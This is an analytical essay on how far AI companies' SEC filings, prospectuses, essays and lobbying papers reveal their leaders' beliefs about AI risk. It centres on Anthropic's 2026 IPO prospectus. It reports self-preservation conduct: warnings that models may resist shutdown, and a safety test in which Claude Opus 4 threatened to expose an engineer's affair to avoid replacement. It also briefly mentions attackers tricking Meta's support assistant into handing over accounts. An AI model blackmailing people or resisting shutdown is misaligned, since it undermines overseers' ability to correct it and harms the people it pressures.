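Companies take a legal risk when they say an event "may" happen after it already has. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) lists three companies that settled SEC charges of presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had occurred: Altaba (formerly Yahoo), which paid $35 million; Facebook, which paid $100 million; and the publisher Pearson. A federal appeals court also let investors' claims against Facebook proceed. Other appeals courts apply the principle more narrowly, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding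 the question.

### Comparing filings with incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one incident. They used language models to sort the incidents, and the passages on AI in the filings, into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that includes discrimination, loss of privacy and security weaknesses. For each incident, they checked whether the company's risk factors covered that type of risk when the harm began, and whether its next filing did. About three quarters of the incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. That left 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after.

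Two of these incidents involved Alphabet, Google's parent company, in November 2024. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had warned in its January 2024 annual report that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", along with inaccuracies, discrimination and other problems, so the researchers counted the incident as covered. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue and press freedom. The researchers counted this incident as missed because Alphabet disclosed no matching risk type before or after it.

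| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents belonged to a risk type that the company never disclosed. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They disclosed it for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which are harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies disclosed the risk type for none of the 65 incidents that harmed the information ecosystem.

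The researchers attribute this pattern to materiality. A person whom an algorithm discriminates against can complain or sue, which costs the company money. Damage to public debate affects everyone but rarely gives anyone a legal claim. Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often described it as a risk to themselves. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type a company had disclosed at some point, the company named only itself as a victim in the relevant passages, through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. The study measured disclosures, not costs, so it doesn't show whether a missed incident cost the company nothing or cost it something that it failed to disclose.

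In either case, the omission reveals very little about private views. Alphabet's leaders may worry constantly about the effect of search on journalism, or never think about it, and the annual report could be the same. An accident that hurts dozens of people can also be too small to affect an investor's view of a company as large as Amazon. In December 2018, a warehouse robot at Amazon punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident named no harm from AI.

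Companies also rarely added to their warnings about a risk after an incident. After 378 of the 845 covered incidents, the company left the relevant passage unchanged, and after 368 it made only changes that added nothing about the risk. It added something about the type of risk after 66 incidents, referred to the technology, product or harm involved after 23, and reported the incident itself after 10. Gemini's message to the student is one of the 368. In its next annual report, Alphabet added "violation of rights of publicity" to the list of AI risks but nothing new about harmful content.

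On 17 April 2026 hackers began tricking Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts, including the former account of the Obama White House. Meta had written in January that its AI initiatives "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities". In its quarterly report of 30 April it changed "may introduce" to "have introduced", without acknowledging the attack. The timing doesn't prove that the attack caused the edit, but a company that knows a risk has materialised has a legal reason to make this change. A shift from "may" to "have" is therefore better evidence of what the company's lawyers knew than the original warning was of what its leaders feared.

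When companies first disclosed AI risks also suggests that they were responding more to general attention than to their own experience. The share of companies in the study that disclosed any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 46% two years later and 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Companies began to disclose a new risk type on 972 occasions, 94% of them in 2023 or later. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company in the previous 12 months. One company disclosed risks involving cyberattacks and weapons at the end of 2022, compared with 45% of companies in 2026. Many boards may have become worried at the same time, or their lawyers may have been responding to the same news coverage and to one another's filings.

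### How far to trust the matching

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and filing passage, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a sample of incidents and every passage in which Opus had found an AI risk. Agreement between Opus and a human labeller was 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These scores are high, but samples of 100 contain few examples of the rarest harms. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence, because models from one developer may make the same mistakes. Their agreement on who had deployed a system was as low as 0.66 in one run, which matters because the deployer's identity can determine whose filings the researchers check.

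The matching is lenient to companies because a passage counts as disclosure if it mentions the right kind of harm. When two models compared 94 covered incidents with the passages matched to them, both classified 89 of the passages as describing the harm that had occurred. Opus classified 43 of those as doing so only in general terms. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure when its Bing chatbot made things up. At Alphabet, only 5 of 27 incidents had a passage about the same kind of system or use. Tesla did much better because it had warned specifically about crashes involving its driver-assistance features.

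The matching also excludes general warnings. Alphabet also wrote that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", which is a warning about social harm but too vague to match any of the risk types in the social group. The finding that companies disclosed only 2% of social system harms depends on how narrow the categories are. With 7 broad domains instead of 24 types, the share of these harms that companies missed falls from 98% to 58%, mainly because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counts as a warning about the information ecosystem. If any mention of any AI harm counts, the share falls to 33%. Companies missed a smaller share of system failures in all three cases, at 33% with 24 types, 33% with 7 domains and 20% when any mention counts.

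To check whether these results were coincidental, the researchers shuffled the risk types at random among each company's incidents in the same year. By chance, 54% of system failures would have had a prior warning, compared with the 62% observed. For social system harms, the figures were 29% by chance and 1% observed. Companies therefore warned of system failures only somewhat more often than chance would predict, and chance does not explain why they so rarely warned of social harms.

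The study hardly covers the companies whose beliefs matter most for catastrophic risk. OpenAI had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, and Anthropic also had many, but neither was filing risk factors with the SEC during the period. The results describe the habits of listed companies and their lawyers, which provide a baseline for reading the prospectuses of companies going public.

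### Mentions, boilerplate and substance

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched the annual reports of a much larger group of companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". Their sample included more than 30,000 reports from more than 7,000 US companies, covering 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% to 43%. Only 2 of the 385 matches that the researchers checked by hand had nothing to do with AI. But a mention in the risk section isn't always a warning. The researchers closely read 495 sentences containing such mentions and discarded 51 as headings or vague references.

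In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, and only 7% did the reverse. The researchers suggest that firms may see serious risks in AI even when it isn't central to what they do. Fear of rivals or hackers who use AI would explain some of this, and so would copying from other companies' filings. Their random sample of such companies included New Era Helium and Bitcoin Depot, whose boards seem unlikely to have each formed an independent view of AI in the same year.

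The close reading covered 444 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms. An average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition, 5 on risks that also matter to society and 2 on reputation. No company in the sample mentioned dangerous AI capabilities or the displacement of workers. Alphabet was one of the 50. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so at least one senior person there had clearly thought about the subject that the company left out of its filing.

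Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate in every group of companies. One example is Meta's sentence that "there are significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI". They acknowledge they had no systematic way to measure how common such language is.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tried to supply one, using British companies. They gathered 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in London and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, in two stages. The model first decided whether a passage about AI described a risk, a use of AI, a supplier or an actual harm. It then graded each passage on risk, use or suppliers from 1 to 3. These are the grades for risk, with the researchers' own examples in shortened form:

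| Grade | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, boilerplate | Could appear unchanged in any report | AI is a fast-changing technology that may affect the business |
| 2, moderate | Names an area of risk, but no mechanism or remedy | AI regulation may affect compliance obligations |
| 3, substantive | Describes a mechanism and gives concrete controls, systems or targets | The company set aside £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date |

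The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, while the share with substantive risk disclosure rose only from 0.3% to 4.3%. About 11% of the 2025 reports that mentioned AI risk contained only boilerplate about it, and nearly four in five received the middle grade. Companies usually named a particular area of risk without elaborating.

The low figure for substance is partly due to the scoring. Each report received the grade that most of its AI risk passages earned, so one detailed paragraph among several vague ones didn't change the grade. The grades are also less certain than the simple counts. Jaworski and Sutton tested their method on 474 passages that one person had labelled. The model found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of the passages it tagged as risk were correctly tagged. But its choices among ten categories of risk only loosely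 matched the person's, and the researchers describe the line between moderate and substantive as inherently subjective. The person also revisited every disagreement after the model had given its answer, which may have increased the agreement between their labels.

Boards may write vaguely because they fear liability, because annual reports encourage hedged language, because they mention AI mainly to show regulators that they are paying attention, or because they have no detailed plans to report. Jaworski and Sutton can't distinguish these causes from the text. They found that 57.8% of reports from London's Main Market mentioned AI risk, but only 6.4% of those from AIM, a market for smaller companies with lighter rules. Larger companies may be more exposed to AI, but the gap is also consistent with rules and advisers producing much of the text.

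Fear of American lawsuits can't fully explain why AI warnings multiplied in US reports, because they also multiplied in the annual reports of British companies, which don't write them under Section 11 or Rule 10b-5. Reports published in London in 2025 mentioned AI risk about as often as US reports for 2024, most of which also appeared in 2025, and both series rose most steeply after ChatGPT's release. The methods differ, so the match may be partly coincidence. Fear of lawsuits is a better explanation for the cautious wording of the warnings than for their increase.

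A substantive passage doesn't prove that a company's executives are afraid. Spending £5 million on complying with the AI Act shows that a company takes the law seriously, but its executives may privately think the law is foolish. Tests for boilerplate are most useful for discarding text, because a sentence that would fit any company has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A specific sentence at least shows that somebody has studied the subject.

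### The precedent of cybersecurity

Cybersecurity disclosures followed a similar pattern. Early studies found that companies' disclosures of security risks were associated with later breaches. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang found that this association weakened after the SEC issued guidance on disclosing such risks in 2011, because companies began to disclose them regardless of their exposure.

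Once disclosure became widespread, a paragraph on hackers did little to distinguish exposed companies from the rest, much like a compulsory warning. These studies tested whether disclosures matched real exposure, which researchers can check against later breaches. Nobody has a comparable record of what executives believed. But if widespread disclosure makes a warning a weaker sign of danger, it probably also makes it a weaker sign that anyone is worried about that danger.

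AI warnings seem to have reached this stage without a similar rule. The SEC has declined to adopt AI-specific disclosure requirements and relies on the general test of materiality. Its public warnings about AI claims may have had some of the effect of formal guidance, and ChatGPT probably had a larger effect. Warnings from before 2023 therefore deserve more weight than later ones with the same wording. Tesla disclosed unreliable driver assistance in February 2016. Microsoft warned in August 2018 that its AI might be flawed or trained on biased data, and might raise concerns about human rights, privacy and jobs. At most 5% of companies in the sample disclosed any of these types of risk before 2023, so Microsoft wasn't following a convention.

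### OpenAI's private offering document

In March 2026 CNBC reported on a prospectus-like document that OpenAI had given to prospective investors in a record private financing round. According to Mint, which relayed CNBC's report, OpenAI warned that Microsoft supplied a substantial portion of its financing and computing power, and that its business "could be adversely affected" if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. The document also covered chip shortages, a regional conflict that might disrupt the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and lawsuits, some of them over suicides allegedly linked to ChatGPT.

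A spokesperson called this "a standard legal risk factor disclosure" and said similar language had been in place for years. Section 11 applies only to registered offerings, so it didn't govern this document, although the ordinary rules against fraud did. OpenAI still used the usual form of warning.

The reply was itself a public position, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to reassure Microsoft, which the spokesperson called a critical long-term partner. The risk was also real. Microsoft had listed OpenAI as a competitor since 2024, and OpenAI had begun to buy computing power from CoreWeave, Google and Oracle. Those purchases are better evidence of concern about dependence than the risk factor is, because a standard sentence can describe something that seriously worries executives or something their lawyers copied from last year's filing. Mint, however, attributes the purchases to heavy demand.

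The spokesperson's defence would apply equally to a warning about catastrophic AI. A reader who accepts it for Microsoft but takes the other warning as an admission of fear needs a reason to treat them differently, such as wording that no other company uses or a figure that no lawyer would volunteer.

### What a filing can show about belief

Filings give better evidence of what a company knew than of what its leaders feared. A named incident, an amount of money or a change in wording from "may" to "have" ties the text to facts that people inside the company knew on a particular date. Even then, the reader learns only that somebody noticed a problem and told the drafters, not how much it worried the chief executive.

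A statement that begins "we believe" deserves a closer look than a warning does. Since the *Omnicare* ruling, lawyers have had reason to ask what supports such a statement before they approve it. The statement is also riskier for an insincere company than for a sincere one, provided that someone could later prove the insincerity. That proof usually comes from internal records, so the deterrent is weaker where executives expect to leave none. A company could also say "We believe our safeguards are adequate" while holding any of a wide range of views about how likely a catastrophe is.

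Omissions are hardest to interpret when the harm falls on the public, because Item 105 covers only harm to investors. They are more informative when a danger threatens the company and its executives have called that danger serious elsewhere. The executives may have changed their minds, thought the danger immaterial, or agreed to leave it out. Anthropic and SpaceX have both filed prospectuses, so readers can compare filings with executives' other statements at companies that build the most advanced models.

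## Anthropic's prospectus compared with its other statements

One way to detect whether a speaker tailors messages to an audience is to compare what they tell different audiences about the same subject at the same time. Anthropic's statements in the autumn of 2026 come close to allowing this comparison. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay for the public, legislators and other developers. The company made its prospectus for investors public on 26 October. On 19 November, when the shares began trading, Amodei issued a message about why he and his co-founders had started the company. He had to sign the prospectus as chief executive, so he was responsible for all three texts.

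A prospectus differs from an essay in legal status, drafters, length and readers, and any of these could explain a difference in wording. The audiences also overlap. All three texts were public and journalists could compare them within hours, so Anthropic had little chance of telling investors something it denied to legislators without being noticed. Differences of emphasis are therefore more likely than contradictions, and a reader can find them only by splitting each text into separate claims and comparing them one by one.

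### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus is 318 pages long according to Michael Hiltzik's L.A. Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and 335 according to CBS News. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts it at 400. The counts probably differ because some include accounts and exhibits, or because software splits a web document into pages differently. The risk section takes up 93 pages according to CBS News and about 94 according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

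Journalists quoted the central warning in two forms. CBS News quotes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while Hiltzik quotes "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" unless companies develop and deploy them responsibly. *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article in Newsbeast that draws on Politico, adds that Anthropic attributed a warning of this kind to researchers and policymakers. The attribution matters more than the difference in wording, because a sentence about what researchers have said can be true whatever Anthropic's founders think, unlike one that begins "we believe".

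On loss of control, Anthropic wrote in its summary of risks that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and later warned that they could "resist shutdown". Drudge Retort's *Anthropic IPO Warns Its AI Could Blackmail People* reproduces a passage about "outputs that could be interpreted as coercive, deceptive, or manipulative, including behavior resembling blackmail". International Business Times reports that Anthropic acknowledged some existing models had already shown self-preserving behaviour, and according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous systems can do. Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose what had already happened, since the SEC has penalised firms for describing past events as mere possibilities.

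Anthropic also warned investors about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It said that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them. But Zvi Mowshowitz found that the core business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop", another name for this process, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

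The prospectus opens with a letter signed by all seven co-founders. It names four kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, economic disruption and abuse by authoritarian governments, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). No SEC rule requires such a letter, so its subjects reveal more about the founders than a standard risk factor would. But founders also use these letters to sell shares, and this one covers remedies only briefly. Alex Randall of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social effects of technology, complained that the letter raises the danger of AI surveillance states and then "moves on, leaving this statement unexplained".

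Anthropic gave figures for its financial commitments and the size of its market but not for its spending on safety, and none of the warnings that journalists quoted includes a probability. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. Anthropic also promised $200 million for work with governments on the economic effects of AI. Mint reports that it effectively put its market at $40 trillion, the estimated value of the world's knowledge work in 2025.

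### What the warning cost

The shares sold well despite the warnings. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November to add third-quarter results and set a price range of $70 to $78 on 10 November. Anthropic's pricing notice (2026) said the registration had taken effect on 18 November and the company was offering 980 million shares at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and later fell to around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

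The seven co-founders together owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. If the warnings had lowered that price by 1%, the founders would have lost about $1.5 billion on paper. The warnings would be a costly signal only if the founders expected investors to mind them. They may have assumed that buyers already knew Anthropic's views and would skim the risk section, or even that investors would see a technology described as dangerous as powerful. We can't tell from the share price which of these they believed in October, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company if its prospectus had contained milder warnings.

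### Five matched claims

The table compares the claims most relevant to how dangerous Anthropic's leaders think AI is. The first column of statements relies on the passages that journalists and thezvi reported.

| Claim | Prospectus, 26 October | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 12 September | Listing-day message, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | "Catastrophic or existential risks" if companies act irresponsibly | Agents might take over the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars | Misuse, economic disruption and possible loss of control |
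| Probability | "Could" and "may" | "Might"; slowing down could "greatly reduce the risk" | "Very real risks", in remarks the same day |
| Time | No date in the quoted warnings | 6 to 12 months for the takeover of the internet | The most difficult safety work "lies ahead" |
| Remedy | Tests before release and safeguards, with no assurance of success | A slower pace across the industry, to gain a year or two for alignment research | More safety research, and repeated checks of each system |
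| Slowing down alone | Only outside evaluators, on thezvi's reading | Outside evaluators alone; a slower pace together with others | Will take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment |

The prospectus describes a more extreme harm than the essay does. It uses the word "existential", whereas the ruined internet described in the essay would be a disaster that people would survive. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to calm investors, it probably would not have kept that word. The essay is more specific about how and when the harm would happen.

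Securities law can explain the missing date. US law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in a company's first public offering. A lawyer would therefore want to delete "6 to 12 months" from a prospectus whether or not Amodei believed it, and would be even less willing to approve a percentage.

The remedies also differ. In a passage of the essay quoted in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Reports of the prospectus emphasize the company's own testing more. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release, that it might get these wrong, and that other developers may not take similar precautions. This emphasis suits shareholders, who are buying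 a stake in one company and want to know how it is run, but it could also lead them to underestimate how much Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down.

Anthropic told investors and the public much the same thing about whether it would slow down alone. This issue is the best test of whether it gave investors a more reassuring account, because a company that slows down while its rivals don't is likely to lose money. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow down unless others do. Amodei had committed the company to much the same position in September, when he offered the evaluators unconditionally and proposed a slower pace for the industry and governments to agree on.

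Amodei's listing-day message is harder to compare with the prospectus because it has two possible meanings. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as writing "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and reports that he said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. He may have meant that the company will hold back any single model until it passes its tests. That agrees with the prospectus, in which Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. He may instead have meant that Anthropic will slow its whole programme even if nobody else does, which would contradict thezvi's account of the filing. Amodei made the promise a day after the registration took effect, and it carries less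 legal weight because he made it outside the offering document. Readers can't tell which he meant until Anthropic has a model that is good enough to sell but has test results that worry its researchers.

### The system card as a third audience

Anthropic also wrote for specialists that autumn, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It released the model in late September, between the essay and the prospectus, so the three documents are close enough in date to compare. The claim about shutdown and blackmail is the most suitable one to check, because a system card can include details of how testers produced a behaviour and how often it occurred.

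The card for an older model, Claude Opus 4, shows how much detail a prospectus can leave out. In 2025 Anthropic's testers had that model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails revealing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. The testers had designed the scenario to leave it few other options, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. A specialist can weigh both the figure and the set-up, but an investor who reads about "behavior resembling blackmail" can't tell whether it happened once or in most runs.

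The same check on Opus 5.5 would help show when the warning dates from. If its testers still saw threats often, "could be interpreted as coercive" mildly describes a problem the company knew about. If they rarely saw any, the prospectus keeps a warning about earlier models, as a legally cautious company would. Neither result would show how worried the founders were, since they could regard a frequent fault as easy to fix or a rare one as the first sign of something much worse.

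### Four readings of the filing

Most press accounts treated the prospectus as an extraordinary warning. Hindustan Times called it one of the wildest of the decade, and David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that "this is not an ordinary technology risk". The prospectus does contain warnings that other companies don't give. Anthropic discussed the possibility that its models "possess or could develop forms of sentience or moral status", and wrote that the entire insurance industry might be too small to cover a catastrophic AI incident. None of the 50 companies whose reports Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read closely had mentioned dangerous AI capabilities.

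However, a company whose models have threatened people in tests has to disclose risks that an ordinary software firm does not, even if nobody at the company is frightened. Journalists also quoted the strangest lines from more than 90 pages, many of which cover familiar subjects such as chip supply and cloud contracts.

thezvi thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He observes that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, that the company treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem, and that it understates its willingness to pay real costs for safety. His reading predicts that Anthropic's leaders would speak more strongly to other audiences and would avoid stating the worst fears as their own. The attribution to "researchers and policymakers" supports him on the second point. So does the wording on blackmail, where the company described outputs that someone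 might interpret as coercive. The comparison with the essay supports him only in part, because Amodei was more urgent there but described a smaller disaster.

Some passages in the prospectus count against thezvi's view that Anthropic hid what safety costs it. Freedom Bunker reports that the company told investors its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons had cost it revenue, after President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to Newsbeast, Anthropic also listed investigations, selective enforcement of rules, lost government contracts and adverse visa decisions as possible consequences of its leaders' views. If Anthropic expected these consequences, Amodei's public warnings put its business at risk, which makes them better evidence of what he believes. But the dispute with the government was partly about weapons and surveillance,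 so it is weaker evidence of whether he fears losing control of AI.

Hiltzik questions Anthropic's stated mission. Anthropic defines its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and he found the capitalised term 42 times. He compared this with the company's admission that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". If the mission were mainly decoration, one would expect the company to invoke it often, promise little and leave no outsider able to enforce it. The repetition is weak evidence, because lawyers repeat a defined term automatically. The other two expectations fit the document better. Public shareholders can't hold the company to its purpose because they can't outvote the founders' single share or the trust that elects most of the directors. However, the same arrangement would let sincere founders give up profit for safety without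 a shareholder revolt. Hiltzik's evidence shows how much investors must trust the founders, but it can't establish whether the founders deserve that trust.

On the lawyers' reading, a prospectus has to cover every risk and promise little, so it should describe extinction and a chip shortage in similar wording. Anthropic's wording closely fits this reading. The company wrote that there is "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and that there can be "no assurance" that its efforts to prevent catastrophe will succeed.

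Legal habit therefore explains most of the wording that the other three readings rely on, including the passive constructions that thezvi noticed and the disclaimers that Hiltzik mocked. It explains the choice of topics less well. Lawyers didn't need the founders to write a letter or to mention loss of control in it, and nothing obliged Anthropic to discuss the moral status of its models. The letter shows that the founders were willing to associate themselves with these concerns in front of investors, but someone who already knew the company's public positions would learn only a little from that about what the founders privately believe.

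### SpaceX's prospectus

If Anthropic included its warning out of legal habit, another AI developer's prospectus should contain something similar. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and its filing covers xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX warned that Grok's brashness and its ability to create "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" might lead to "reputational damage" or a backlash from users and advertisers. Gizmodo found no sign that the filing listed philosophical opposition to AI as a business risk. CNBC had reported that Anthropic's prospectus would cover the public backlash against AI.

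Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 or 20%. The passages Gizmodo describes are about embarrassment and lost advertising. A reader who knew only those passages would badly misjudge what Musk has said elsewhere, and the gap is wider than any in the table above. This difference also suggests that companies have some freedom in how they write about AI, since lawyers for SpaceX and Anthropic worked under the same liability rules and both companies employ people who talk openly about catastrophe.

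SpaceX's filing is an imperfect comparison because it came before the alarming events and essays of the late summer. SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites, so a failure of Grok would damage it less than a failure of Claude would damage Anthropic. That difference in materiality could by itself justify SpaceX discussing AI risk more briefly. The most useful check is whether SpaceX's filing anywhere describes advanced AI as an existential danger. If it does, Anthropic's sentence looks more like boilerplate for AI developers. Otherwise, Anthropic chose to include a warning that a competitor with the same legal exposure left out, and the sentence should get a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1.

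### Reading the drafts

The drafts of a prospectus may reveal who wanted which sentence, though the finished version doesn't. Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026. Under the SEC's procedure, a company must publish the registration statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. Anthropic published its filings on 26 October and set its price range 15 days later.

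The June draft is a good baseline because it predates *We Must Pace the Frontier* by more than three months. If it said "we believe advanced AI could pose existential risks" and the October version said "researchers and policymakers have warned" of them, somebody removed the company's statement of its own belief, which would strongly support thezvi's reading. If the warning first appeared in a draft from late September, that month's public argument would be the likely cause. If the wording never changed, the founders and lawyers had settled it before June, and readers couldn't tell from the drafts which of them proposed it. Readers can apply the same test to the passages on "closing the loop" and to the November amendments.

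Letters between the SEC's staff and a company can show whether the regulator caused a change in the prospectus. The staff send comments on each draft, and the company replies in writing. They often ask a company to support claims such as Anthropic's "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", or to give risks as much prominence as benefits. If they asked Anthropic to move the risk of loss of control nearer the front, its placement would not be evidence of the founders' priorities. The SEC releases these letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic is about 17 December 2026.

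Even a complete set of drafts and letters omits the earliest stages of writing. Lawyers had already worked on the first version the SEC received, and any argument among the founders about how frankly to write would have taken place in emails and meetings. A company can also ask the SEC to withhold parts of its replies from the public.

### The quiet period

A company can't freely explain what its prospectus means during an offering. US securities law restricts how it may promote its shares before and during the sale, and the SEC may treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Lawyers call this period of restrictions the quiet period, and it usually lasts until 25 days after a listing. Companies may still publish ordinary business news during it. When Playboy published an interview with Google's founders during Google's quiet period in 2004, the company added the full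 text to its prospectus.

Hiltzik asked Anthropic about the points in his column, but the company declined to answer, citing these rules. Its silence isn't evidence of whether it is worried, because worried and unworried companies receive the same legal advice.

The restrictions also make it harder to compare the prospectus with Amodei's essay. By 12 September the draft prospectus had been with the SEC for more than three months, so the company's lawyers had good reason to read the essay before he published it, and they might have asked him to remove anything that sounded like a sales pitch or conflicted with the filing. The essay may therefore be more guarded than one he would have written a year earlier, and the lawyers may be part of the reason the two texts agree about slowing down alone. But he could still write fairly freely, since he predicted a possible takeover of the internet while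 the restrictions applied. He published his second essay on 30 November, about two weeks before the usual restrictions end. If his warnings become much stronger after mid-December without any new event to explain it, he was probably holding something back during the offering.

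## Lobbying, testimony and responses to government consultations

The quiet period restricts how a company promotes its shares, but it hardly affects what the company tells governments. A company writes a prospectus largely to satisfy the law, whereas it submits lobbying papers, testimony and consultation responses because it wants something. Readers can therefore usually see what the company was asking for, which they need to know to judge claims it could easily make without believing them. But this also gives the company a motive to exaggerate, and the law does little to stop it.

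### What the law punishes

American law gives people wide freedom to petition the government, even dishonestly. In the 1950s a group of railroads paid for a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and passed the material off as the work of independent groups. The truckers sued under antitrust law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads because antitrust law doesn't apply to attempts to influence legislation, even deceptive ones.

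Lying about facts is riskier because Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly make a materially false statement to the federal government, whether or not the speaker is under oath. The law covers comments to federal agencies, but in Congress it covers only administrative matters and authorised investigations or reviews, so a letter about a bill will often fall outside it. Witnesses who lie under oath can also commit perjury. However, the Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer isn't perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead.

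Much of what companies tell legislators is prediction or opinion. Prosecutors could hardly charge an executive for saying that a bill would slow innovation, since they would have to prove that he didn't believe it. But if he said that a model had passed a particular test, they could use internal records to show that the claim was false when he made it. Specific factual claims in testimony therefore deserve more trust than the forecasts around them.

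Lobbying disclosures reveal even less about belief. Companies that lobby the federal government must report each quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised, but not which side they took. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Washington had clearly become more important to the company, but it could have spent the money lobbying for strict rules or for none. TIME reported in April 2024 that companies whose chief executives had publicly called for regulation often favoured permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings with congressional offices. Its sources had attended the meetings or knew about them, but they didn't supply transcripts. A written record of private lobbying is better evidence, and TIME had obtained one from Brussels a year earlier.

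### OpenAI's paper on the EU AI Act

In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. TIME got it from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which places heavy duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on "high-risk" uses of AI like selecting job applicants. Legislators were debating whether a general-purpose system should count as high-risk because customers might use it in these ways.

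OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that customers could use the language model, which it then sold, for high-risk purposes. It objected to an amendment to the EU's AI Act that would have classified systems as high-risk if their text could pass for a person's, and proposed relying on the Act's labelling rules instead. It also asked to be allowed to make safety updates without a new official assessment each time, and for exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

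One of OpenAI's arguments would have made sense whether or not the company was worried about risk. The draft exempted developers from the high-risk duties if their instructions forbade high-risk uses, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI pointed out that a developer who investigated misuse would lose the exemption, while one who never looked would keep it. It proposed exempting developers who banned high-risk uses, regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The flaw was real, but the change would also have required little new work from OpenAI, which said it already did much of this.

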